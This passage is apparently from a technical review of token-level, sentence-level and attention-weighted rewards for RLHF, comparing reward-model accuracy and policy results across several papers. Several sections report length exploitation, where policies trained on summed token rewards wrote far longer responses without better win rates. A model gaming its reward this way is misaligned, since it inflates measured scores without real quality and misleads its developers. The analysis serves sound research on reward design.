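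*Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) compared last-token scores with scores averaged over all tokens in best-of-N selection. On one set of harmful prompts, selecting by the last-token score reduced the share of unsafe responses from 32.5% to 18.7%, while selecting by the average reduced it only to 31.6%. Averaging did worse on seven of eight measures. This is expected if the reward model was trained only on its last output, as the standard recipe implies, because almost all the scores in the average would then come from positions where no loss was applied.

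### Better scores for half a response

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* trains temporally coherent reward models, in which the output at every token is trained to predict the final score. This method doesn't use attention weights over token rewards, but it tests whether making the intermediate outputs meaningful improves the final score.

Given only half of each response, the coherent models picked the preferred one in 58 to 89% of pairs, with the highest figures for the two largest models, while the standard models did little better than chance. The table gives the accuracy on complete responses. The first three columns use held-out pairs from the training dataset. The last three give overall scores on RewardBench 2, a harder successor of RewardBench in which most items require picking the best of four responses, so guessing gets roughly 25%. The log-ratio models score a response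 by summing DPO's token rewards.

| Starting model | Standard | Coherent | Log-ratio | Standard, RewardBench 2 | Coherent, RewardBench 2 | Log-ratio, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 22.4 | 29.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 28.7 | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 89.7 | 83.3 | – | – | 51.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 90.4 | 83.0 | 47.4 | 53.2 | 51.7 |
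| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 93.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 74.4 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 92.5 | 84.4 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 52.5 |

On held-out pairs, the coherent models were between 0.6 points worse and 0.4 points better than the standard ones, and the average difference was almost exactly zero. The extra loss terms treat the final score as a fixed target, so they can improve it only through the parameters that all positions share.

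The results are better on unfamiliar data. The coherent models scored higher on RewardBench 2 in five of the six comparisons, by 6 to 9 points for three of the weaker models and by about 1 point for two of the stronger ones. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 1.1 points lower, which contradicts the paper's statement that the method consistently does better at larger sizes. In another experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and three preference datasets, the coherent model was more accurate in four of the six cases where the training and test datasets differed. The changes ranged from −1.6 to +3.7 points.

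Unlike RewardBench, ProcessBench tests whether a model assigns credit to the right parts of a response. The model must find the first wrong step in a solution to a mathematics problem, or recognise that there is none. The F1 score combines its accuracies on flawed and correct solutions. A coherent model trained on mathematics data with only final-answer labels had an average F1 of 44.9. The same trained model averaged only 24.7 when the paper instead used Attention Based Credit, which splits a finished score among tokens according to the reward model's attention.

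That is unusually direct evidence, because only the way of dividing the score changed. The comparison is not entirely fair to attention, since training had made the prefix scores meaningful but had done nothing comparable for the attention weights. But attention also has a built-in limitation here. Its shares all have the same sign, so the running total of a solution with a positive score can never fall at a mistake. Models trained on labels for individual steps reached up to 78.3.

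### Scores built from token probabilities

DPO's log-ratios are a common source of token rewards, but in the table, the log-ratio models were 5.7 to 10.9 points less accurate on held-out pairs than standard reward models. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two kinds of model were trained with different software and learning rates. Razin and colleagues study the same gap using the same data, loss and starting model for both.

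Their explanation is that log-ratio models depend more on the exact words of a response. The simplest case has responses of a single token and hidden states that stay fixed during training. Suppose the training pair prefers "Yes" to "No", and the test pair is "Certainly" against "Never". A response-level model scores a response as $u^\top h$, with $h$ the hidden state after reading it. A training step of size $\eta$ moves $u$ towards $h_{\text{Yes}} - h_{\text{No}}$, so the score of a new response with hidden state $\bar h$ changes by

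$$\eta\,(1-p)\,\bar h^\top (h_{\text{Yes}} - h_{\text{No}}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. If "Certainly" has a hidden state similar to that of "Yes", its score rises too.

A language model instead gives each token $a$ a separate vector $U_a$, and the token's logit after the prompt is $U_a^\top h_x$. The difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" is $(U_{\text{Yes}} - U_{\text{No}})^\top h_x$, because the softmax's normalising term cancels. Training therefore changes only those two vectors. The vectors for "Certainly" and "Never" stay as they were in the reference model, so the two words have equal log-ratios and the model can't rank one above the other. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting the model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, however long it trains.

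Log-ratio models can do worse than chance on longer responses. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained small response-level and log-ratio models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model ranked every pair correctly on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the response-level models were still perfect, but the log-ratio models ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly. The analysis suggests this happens because, when two different words are both likely in the same place, raising the reward of one can lower the reward of the other.

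The same pattern appears in a weaker form on realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. The response-level models won most comparisons on the original test set and on these versions, although their accuracy also dropped on the paraphrases and translations. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for the models, the log-ratio models did as well or better.

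A rival explanation is that a log-ratio model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These cycles are much easier to check than to find. A log-ratio model told valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the response-level model, but it couldn't produce any valid cycles.

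The weakness comes from using token probabilities as rewards, not from adding up token rewards. If the attention weights and hidden states stay fixed, a training step in an attention-weighted model with a linear head uses the pooled hidden states in the same way that a response-level model uses its last hidden state. Responses with similar meanings can therefore still get similar scores. But *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* applies attention weights to DPO's log-ratios, so its rewards still come from token probabilities and the risk remains.

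## Results when policies are trained on token rewards

The most direct way to test token rewards is to train policies on them and evaluate how the policies behave. The first such test of attention-weighted rewards used simulated robots rather than text.

### Step rewards for simulated robots

Kim and colleagues trained agents on fixed datasets of recorded behaviour. The tasks were steering a four-legged robot through a maze (AntMaze), making one- and two-legged robots move forward, and using a robot arm to lift a cube or move a can. A preference model, trained on 100 to 1,000 comparisons of three-second clips per dataset, supplied the reward for every recorded step.

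The table compares the Preference Transformer with a two-layer network, which takes only the current state and action as input, and an LSTM, which also takes the history. These two models also reward every step, but they add up the rewards with equal weights. The scores are averages over four datasets with eight runs each. In the first two groups of tasks, a random agent scores 0 and an expert 100. For the robot arm, the scores are success rates in per cent.

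| Tasks | Source of preferences | Two-layer network | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | People | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| AntMaze | Script | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 | 58.79 |
| Locomotion | People | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| Locomotion | Script | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 | 84.37 |
| Robot arm | People | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |
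| Robot arm | Script | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 | 78.56 |

With human preferences, the Preference Transformer more than doubled the AntMaze score of either competitor. Its average locomotion score was also much higher than the two-layer network's, but 86% of that gap came from one dataset, on which the Preference Transformer scored 84.5 and the two-layer network scored 11.6.

The experiment doesn't compare step rewards with a single reward at the end, because all three learned models reward every step. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the attention weights. The Preference Transformer differs from the other two in architecture as well as weighting, and Kim and colleagues didn't include a transformer with equal weights.

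The scripted preferences partly test whether the Preference Transformer's lead comes from weighting steps unequally. The script always picks the clip with the higher sum of hand-written rewards, so every step counts equally and there are no unequal weights to learn. The Preference Transformer still beat the two-layer network by 24 points on AntMaze, compared with 29 points when people chose the clips. Most of its lead therefore probably comes from the transformer itself rather than the weighting.

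The comparison with the LSTM gives more support to the weights. When human labels replaced scripted ones, the Preference Transformer's lead on AntMaze grew from 11 to 25 points, and on locomotion a deficit of 5 points became a lead of 13. That fits the idea that people give some moments more weight than others. However, the labelers were the paper's authors, and their instructions made a single moment decisive by telling them to mark down a clip in which the ant fell, even if it ended closer to the goal.

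### Attention shares against an even split

Chan and colleagues tested Attention Based Credit on text with PPO. A GPT-2 policy wrote film reviews, a policy with 6 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, and one with 7 billion answered questions in single-turn dialogue. In each task, they kept the response's total reward and the PPO settings the same and changed only how the reward was divided among the tokens. They divided it in proportion to the reward model's attention, gave it all to the last token, or split it equally. The equal split controls for the benefit of simply rewarding tokens earlier in the response.

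| Task | Attention shares | Last token only | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

The numbers are rewards averaged over training, with 95% confidence intervals, so they depend on how fast a policy improved as well as how good it became.

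In dialogue, equal shares produced 0.66 of the 0.77 gain, or 86%. Attention added the other 0.11, which is small but, judging by the intervals, probably not due to chance. For summaries, the intervals overlap, so there may be no difference.

Attention made a large difference only on film reviews. Compared with a final reward, dividing the reward by attention raised the mean reward by 1.11, while dividing it equally lowered it by 0.61. The policy trained with attention shares also reached the final-reward policy's best level in fewer than half as many steps. But the score in this task was a sentiment classifier's output for "positive" minus its output for "negative", not the output of a human preference model. A review's sentiment often depends on single words such as "wonderful", so this task is close to ideal for dividing a score by attention. Dividing a score is much harder when a response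 has one false sentence among several true ones.

The film review experiment also had a second control, in which the shares came from the policy's own attention. This did slightly better than equal shares and about as well as a final reward. The reward model's attention therefore seems to contain useful information, since unequal shares alone don't explain the gain.

Chan and colleagues also varied the mixing parameter $\beta$, which sets how much of the score is distributed according to attention. The mean reward rose steadily with $\beta$ and was highest at 1. Attention shares that depend on how the response ends can assign credit wrongly, and that error grows with $\beta$. On film reviews, the benefit of using attention shares evidently outweighed this error.

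In another experiment, Chan and colleagues forced the reviews to be a set length, ranging from 20–30 tokens to 140–160 tokens. As the reviews got longer, more of the runs with only a final reward became unstable and lost a good policy they had already learned. The runs that didn't fail performed about as well as those with short reviews. All the dense rewards prevented these failures, including the one that split the reward equally among tokens, so this benefit doesn't require attention. They did little tuning and acknowledge that other settings might also have stabilised the runs with only a final reward.

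For dialogue, they also used AlpacaEval's automatic judge to compare the finished policies, and it preferred the policy with attention shares to the one with a final reward in 69.3% of cases, with a margin of 1.6 points. They didn't report the same comparison for equal shares, which had earned nearly as much reward, so we can't tell how much of the 69.3% is due to attention. In Koo and colleagues' later runs, the gain from attention was much smaller and about the size of the uncertainty.

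Chan and colleagues attribute the better dialogue policy partly to the value model, whose loss was much lower with attention shares. But the loss can fall without better predictions, because attention shares, like equal shares, reduce the variance of the reward still to come. With equal shares, that variance, averaged over all positions, is about a third of what it would be with a single reward at the end, so a value model that had learned only the average return at each position would have about a third of the loss.

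These results are from 2024, and the models were small even then. For the two larger policies, Chan and colleagues froze the weights, compressed them to four bits to fit on a single graphics card, and trained only small adapters on top.

### Token rewards and longer answers

Qiu and colleagues used more recent models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to get one policy and used the existing Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT as the other. They then trained both with Reinforce++, which uses PPO's clipped objective but no value model. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each trained policy's responses with those of the same policy before reinforcement learning.

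The benchmarks were again AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval also provides a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the policy would win if both responses were equally long.

| Policy | Reward model and payment | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Length | Arena-Hard | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Response-level, at the end | 55.97 | 71.55 | 467 | 74.90 | 481 |
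| 3B | Token-level, at every token | 55.06 | 70.06 | 2,190 | 74.70 | 2,016 |
| 3B | Response-level, at every sentence | 57.90 | 54.91 | 219 | 48.80 | 220 |
| 3B | Sentence-level, at the end | 60.32 | 77.27 | 623 | 74.40 | 583 |
| 3B | Sentence-level, at every sentence | 60.32 | 78.39 | 558 | 76.00 | 638 |
| 8B | Response-level, at the end | 59.73 | 69.25 | 1,587 | 58.70 | 2,044 |
| 8B | Token-level, at every token | 60.88 | 73.60 | 2,105 | 63.80 | 2,278 |
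| 8B | Response-level, at every sentence | 65.03 | 68.76 | 1,437 | 61.40 | 1,936 |
| 8B | Sentence-level, at the end | 63.41 | 70.87 | 1,550 | 58.70 | 2,063 |
| 8B | Sentence-level, at every sentence | 71.52 | 75.65 | 1,447 | 63.00 | 2,021 |

On the 3B model, token rewards and response-level rewards produced similar win rates, differing by at most 1.5 points, roughly the standard error of a single rate. But the average response length grew from 467 to 2,190. These must be character counts, since Qiu and colleagues capped AlpacaEval responses at 512 tokens. At a little over four characters per token, the average response was close to that cap, which may be all that stopped it from growing further.

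This result is expected because the reward model in that row uses a plain sum of token rewards. It is evidence against plain sums, not against attention-weighted rewards.

Qiu and colleagues attribute a clear drop in the length-controlled win rate to this length exploitation, but on the 3B model the drop is only 0.9 points. The length correction took about 15 points off both policies, although one wrote nearly five times as much as the other. The correction evidently doesn't grow in proportion to length, so it shouldn't be trusted to correct for such a large difference in length.

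The 8B model trained on token rewards scored 4.4 points higher on AlpacaEval and 5.1 points higher on Arena-Hard than the one trained on response-level rewards. Its AlpacaEval responses were a third longer, and controlling for length reduced the gain to 1.2 points. Its Arena-Hard responses were only 11% longer, so length is a less obvious explanation for that gain.

Sentence rewards had the best length-controlled win rates on both models. They beat response-level rewards by 4.4 points on the 3B model and 11.8 points on the 8B model, whose AlpacaEval responses also became 9% shorter. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 1.1 and 4.3 points, but the benchmark has 500 prompts, so even the larger gain could be noise.

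Several details make the 3B results uncertain. Each policy was trained only once. The length-controlled win rate ranged from 58.8% to 65.9% depending on which model split the responses into sentences, and this 7.1-point range is larger than the 4.4-point gain from sentence rewards. The paper also gives two length-controlled win rates, 60.3% and 58.8%, for what appears to be the same policy.

The paper's sample responses aren't much help either. Asked about odd Christmas traditions, the token-reward policy says that English adults fill their own stockings, which Qiu and colleagues mark as false. The sentence-reward policy's response opens with the same claim, word for word, but they leave it unmarked.

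### Whether the attention weights helped the policy

Qiu and colleagues also trained the 3B policy on rewards from simpler versions of their sentence model. When the reward model averaged its prefix scores, the policy won 70.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons with 388 characters per response. Weighting the scores by attention raised the win rate to 75.5% and the length to 501 characters, but the length-controlled win rate barely changed, from 59.5% to 59.3%. The full method, which uses weighted differences between prefix scores, raised the length-controlled rate to 60.3%.

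A repeat of the comparison omitted the special marker after each sentence. Attention weights again raised the raw win rate, from 73.9% to 75.8%, but this time lowered the length-controlled win rate from 57.4% to 56.0%. Taking differences as well raised the length-controlled rate to 60.3%. On this model, learned weights alone therefore seem to have produced longer responses that won more often, but not better responses of a given length. This is the closest to a direct test of attention weighting in policy training, and each variant was run only once.

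### Rewards for short segments

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, compared rewards for responses, sentences, tokens and segments. A segment is a short run of tokens that are easy to predict from what comes before. A new segment starts wherever the starting policy's next-token entropy is above a threshold, meaning the policy was unsure how to continue. The idea is that a word or phrase carries enough meaning to deserve a reward, whereas many tokens are fragments of words.

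This experiment shows what finer rewards can do under PPO with a value model. It doesn't test attention either, because their reward model averages the segment rewards with equal weights. During policy training, they divide each segment's reward equally among its tokens.

The next table gives their results, with GPT-4 models as judges. AlpacaEval here compares responses with those of a version of GPT-4, so the win rates are much lower than those Qiu and colleagues report. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations that the judge rates from 1 to 10.

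| Starting policy | Reward for each | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Characters | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini Instruct | Response | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2,164 | 31.3 | 7.46 |
| Phi-3-mini Instruct | Sentence | 25.56 | 32.92 | 2,626 | 32.8 | 7.51 |
| Phi-3-mini Instruct | Token | 27.82 | 26.46 | 1,940 | 27.2 | 7.58 |
| Phi-3-mini Instruct | Segment | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 | 7.65 |
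| Phi-3.1-mini SFT | Response | 19.39 | 14.78 | 1,542 | 19.5 | 7.26 |
| Phi-3.1-mini SFT | Token | 22.48 | 19.25 | 1,687 | 23.2 | 7.43 |
| Phi-3.1-mini SFT | Segment | 26.19 | 23.85 | 1,795 | 28.5 | 7.49 |
| Llama-3-8B SFT | Response | 21.20 | 20.99 | 2,218 | 18.7 | 7.11 |
| Llama-3-8B SFT | Token | 23.84 | 20.87 | 1,744 | 26.0 | 7.13 |
| Llama-3-8B SFT | Segment | 25.11 | 28.57 | 2,264 | 30.4 | 7.15 |

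Segment rewards did best on every measure of quality. Token rewards raised the length-controlled win rate on all three models, by 0.8 to 3.1 points, but lowered the Arena-Hard win rate on Phi-3-mini Instruct by 4.1 points.

Training on token rewards did not make responses much longer here. On AlpacaEval, they were shorter than with response-level rewards for two of the three models. Token rewards therefore don't always lead to length exploitation. This result probably differs from Qiu and colleagues' because the reward model here averages its token rewards instead of summing them.

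In January 2025, Yang and colleagues added some of these results to their earlier paper on token-level guidance as evidence of a "strong gain" from token rewards. Their Llama-3-8B figures match the token row in the table, not the segment row, so they are correctly labeled as token-reward results. They also list a larger gain on Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, where token rewards raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval rate from 40.8% to 45.8% and the Arena-Hard rate from 36.6% to 49.3%. The update leaves out Phi-3-mini Instruct, the model on which token rewards did worse on Arena-Hard.

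The sentence rewards in the table did poorly on length-controlled win rate, which seems to contradict Qiu and colleagues. But Yin and colleagues split text at commas and colons as well as full stops, so their "sentences" are often clauses, and they don't weight these segments by attention.

### Better scores or earlier payment

A finer reward model might help because it scores complete responses more accurately, or because the policy learns more from rewards that arrive during the response. Both groups separated these explanations by changing which reward model was paired with which reward timing. In one test, the policy receives the finer model's total as a single reward at the end. In the other, an ordinary response-level model supplies a reward for every sentence or segment. The table compares the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates.

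| Experiment | Response-level model, paid at the end | Finer model, paid at the end | Finer model, paid along the way | Response-level model, paid along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, 3B | 55.97 | 60.32 | 60.32 | 57.90 |
| Qiu and colleagues, 8B | 59.73 | 63.41 | 71.52 | 65.03 |
| Yin and colleagues, Phi-3-mini | 27.05 | 27.15 | 31.05 | 14.39 |

Two of three comparisons support dense rewards, which are given throughout a response. On Qiu and colleagues' 3B model, the entire gain came from the finer-grained reward model's better scores. On their 8B model, better scores account for 3.7 of the 11.8 points gained, and dense rewards account for the other 8.1. On Phi-3-mini, better scores added almost nothing, while dense rewards added 3.9 points. Qiu and colleagues also found that dense rewards on the 8B model led to higher scores from the same reward model within the same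 training time.

Neither group included a control that splits the score equally. This is a real gap for Yin and colleagues, since PPO can benefit even from an uninformative split. It matters less for Qiu and colleagues. Their algorithm sums all future rewards without discounting, so the first sentence gets credit for the full score whether the reward is given at the end or spread across the response. The benefit must come from later sentences, whose credit no longer includes the rewards for earlier ones.

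The results show little of the bias towards longer responses that one would expect from Qiu and colleagues' sentence weights. With the same sentence-level model, policies rewarded throughout the response wrote shorter responses than policies rewarded at the end in three of the four comparisons.

The results in the last column are the most erratic. Qiu and colleagues conclude from them that a response-level model gives inaccurate rewards for sentences. The 3B policy's results fit that conclusion, since its responses shrank to 219 characters and it lost slightly more than half of its Arena-Hard comparisons with the policy before training. But the 8B policy did better on both the length-controlled rate and Arena-Hard than it did with an ordinary final reward.

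Using the change in prefix score as the token reward doesn't alter the best policy, but noisy rewards for intermediate tokens could explain the 3B result. Another possibility is that the last reward used the score at the final full stop instead of at the end-of-response marker, where the model had learned to produce its score. The rewards would then add up to a score that the preference loss never trained.

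Yin and colleagues saw a more severe failure. When they trained Phi-3-mini with segment rewards from a response-level model, its length-controlled win rate fell to 14.4%, from 18.9% before any reinforcement learning. If they rewarded each segment with the raw score rather than the change in score, there is no guarantee about the best policy. Either way, the intermediate outputs of an ordinary reward model are a risky source of rewards.

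### How normalisation can decide the result

PPO implementations usually subtract a mean from the reward and divide by a standard deviation to keep training stable. Both are easy to estimate when each response gets one reward, but with segment rewards it isn't obvious which mean to subtract, because typical rewards may differ between the start and end of a response.

Yin and colleagues express a segment's position as $p = t/T$, where $t$ is its index and $T$ the number of segments in the response. They then fit

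$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma$$

to rewards on existing responses, and normalise every segment reward with the values for its position. They compared this with three simpler choices on Phi-3-mini.

| Normalisation of segment rewards | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Characters | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.64 | 2,446 | 29.9 |
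| One mean and standard deviation for all segments | 17.34 | 2,420 | 31.3 |
| Mean and standard deviation of last segments | 20.30 | 2,551 | 29.2 |
| Fitted to position | 31.05 | 2,257 | 34.0 |

A final reward from a response-level model gave 27.05% on the same measure. Segment rewards scored 4 points higher than this with one normaliser and 7 to 10 points lower with the others. The choice of normaliser had a larger effect than the choice between segments and whole responses.

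Normalising rewards by subtracting a mean from every segment can act as a penalty on length. If the average segment reward is 0.3, a response with 40 average segments has a total reward of 12 and one with 20 has 6, but after the subtraction both have 0. If rewards also drift with position, subtracting a single mean leaves them too high at positions where they are typically high, which could explain why using one mean for all segments did so badly.

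This makes comparisons between token rewards and response-level rewards hard to interpret unless both were tuned equally. Yin and colleagues state that they tuned their baselines for a fair comparison, but a poor result for a type of token reward may still be due more to its normaliser than to the reward itself. Attention Based Credit avoids part of the problem, because one can normalise the response's score before dividing it among the tokens.

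### Attention weights without reinforcement learning

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* applies attention weights to DPO's log-ratios. Before training, its method, AttentionPO, prompts the model to judge the two responses in a pair and answer with the letter A or B. Each response token's weight is the last layer's attention from that letter to the token, averaged over the heads and over both orders of the responses. The first token is often an attention sink, so it gets an average weight instead.

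The paper compares AttentionPO with twelve other methods on two 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The strongest competitor on AlpacaEval was SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides by response length.

| Starting policy | Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base SFT | DPO | 22.88 | 17.70 | 6.54 | 38.54 |
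| Base SFT | SimPO | 32.26 | 29.11 | 6.13 | 47.01 |
| Base SFT | AttentionPO | 21.55 | 20.23 | 6.52 | 49.72 |
| Instruct | DPO | 49.02 | 44.72 | 6.73 | 53.98 |
| Instruct | SimPO | 56.79 | 47.73 | 6.51 | 54.94 |
| Instruct | AttentionPO | 60.77 | 58.29 | 7.19 | 52.06 |

AttentionPO had the best average rank on both models, but its gains over DPO were inconsistent. On the base model, it beat DPO by 11 points on Arena-Hard but was slightly behind on length-controlled AlpacaEval. On the Instruct model, it led by almost 12 points on AlpacaEval but trailed by 2 on Arena-Hard. An attention weight that reliably identified the important tokens should help on both benchmarks.

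The weights change training substantially. On the base model, a preferred response has 269 tokens on average, so equal weights would be about 0.004 each. The highest-weighted token gets 0.124 on average, over 30 times as much. Because AttentionPO multiplies the weighted sum by the response's length, that token's log-ratio also counts over 30 times as much as it would in DPO.

It is less clear whether those are the right tokens. The paper's list of tokens with the highest average weights includes "True", "Yes", "No" and "Neutral", which it describes as judgement words. But such words are often most or all of a short answer. If the weights in a five-token answer were equal, each token would get 0.2, which is more than nearly every weight on the list. The list may therefore mostly show which words appear in short responses.

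The layer comparison raises a similar doubt. AttentionPO worked best with attention from the last layer, but the first layer did better than the middle ones. A transformer's first layer has only just started to combine information between tokens, so its attention can hardly reflect a judgement of which response is better. If its attention weights also work well, part of the benefit may come from something simpler, such as emphasising certain words wherever they occur.

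Combining attention across all layers lowered every score on the Instruct model. Asking the model to rate the importance of parts of each response from 1 to 5, and using the ratings as weights, gave 57.95% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 61.41% on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard score was over 9 points higher than AttentionPO's. This training used about a sixth of the pairs, but made up to five passes over them instead of one. Explicit ratings can therefore compete with attention even with far fewer examples.

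Dropping the factor for response length raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval to 62.0% but lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard from 52.1% to 44.6%. Shuffling each response's weights among its tokens would be a useful further control, because it would keep the weights equally concentrated but remove any information about which tokens matter.

### Gains per update and gains per hour

Most of these comparisons give each method the same prompts or the same number of passes, but not necessarily the same amount of computation. This matters most for methods that estimate a token's value by sampling several continuations from it. Even if such a method improves the policy more with each update, it can still do worse in the same amount of time than a method whose updates take less computation.

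Attention rewards require no extra sampling, and computing the weights in Attention Based Credit takes almost no extra compute. A policy that needs half as many updates should therefore train in about half the time, provided its responses aren't longer. AttentionPO adds two forward passes per preference pair. Segment rewards need next-token probabilities from the starting policy, which PPO already computes for the KL penalty.

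Finding sentence boundaries takes time too. Qiu and colleagues' largest segmentation model made reinforcement learning take 19.7% longer than their default, with similar results.

Longer responses can add more computation than calculating the token rewards does. On the 3B model, the policy trained with token rewards produced responses 4.7 times as long as those from the policy trained with response-level rewards. Because a policy generates text one token at a time, each update would take far more computation even if calculating the token rewards took none, and the win rates were no higher.
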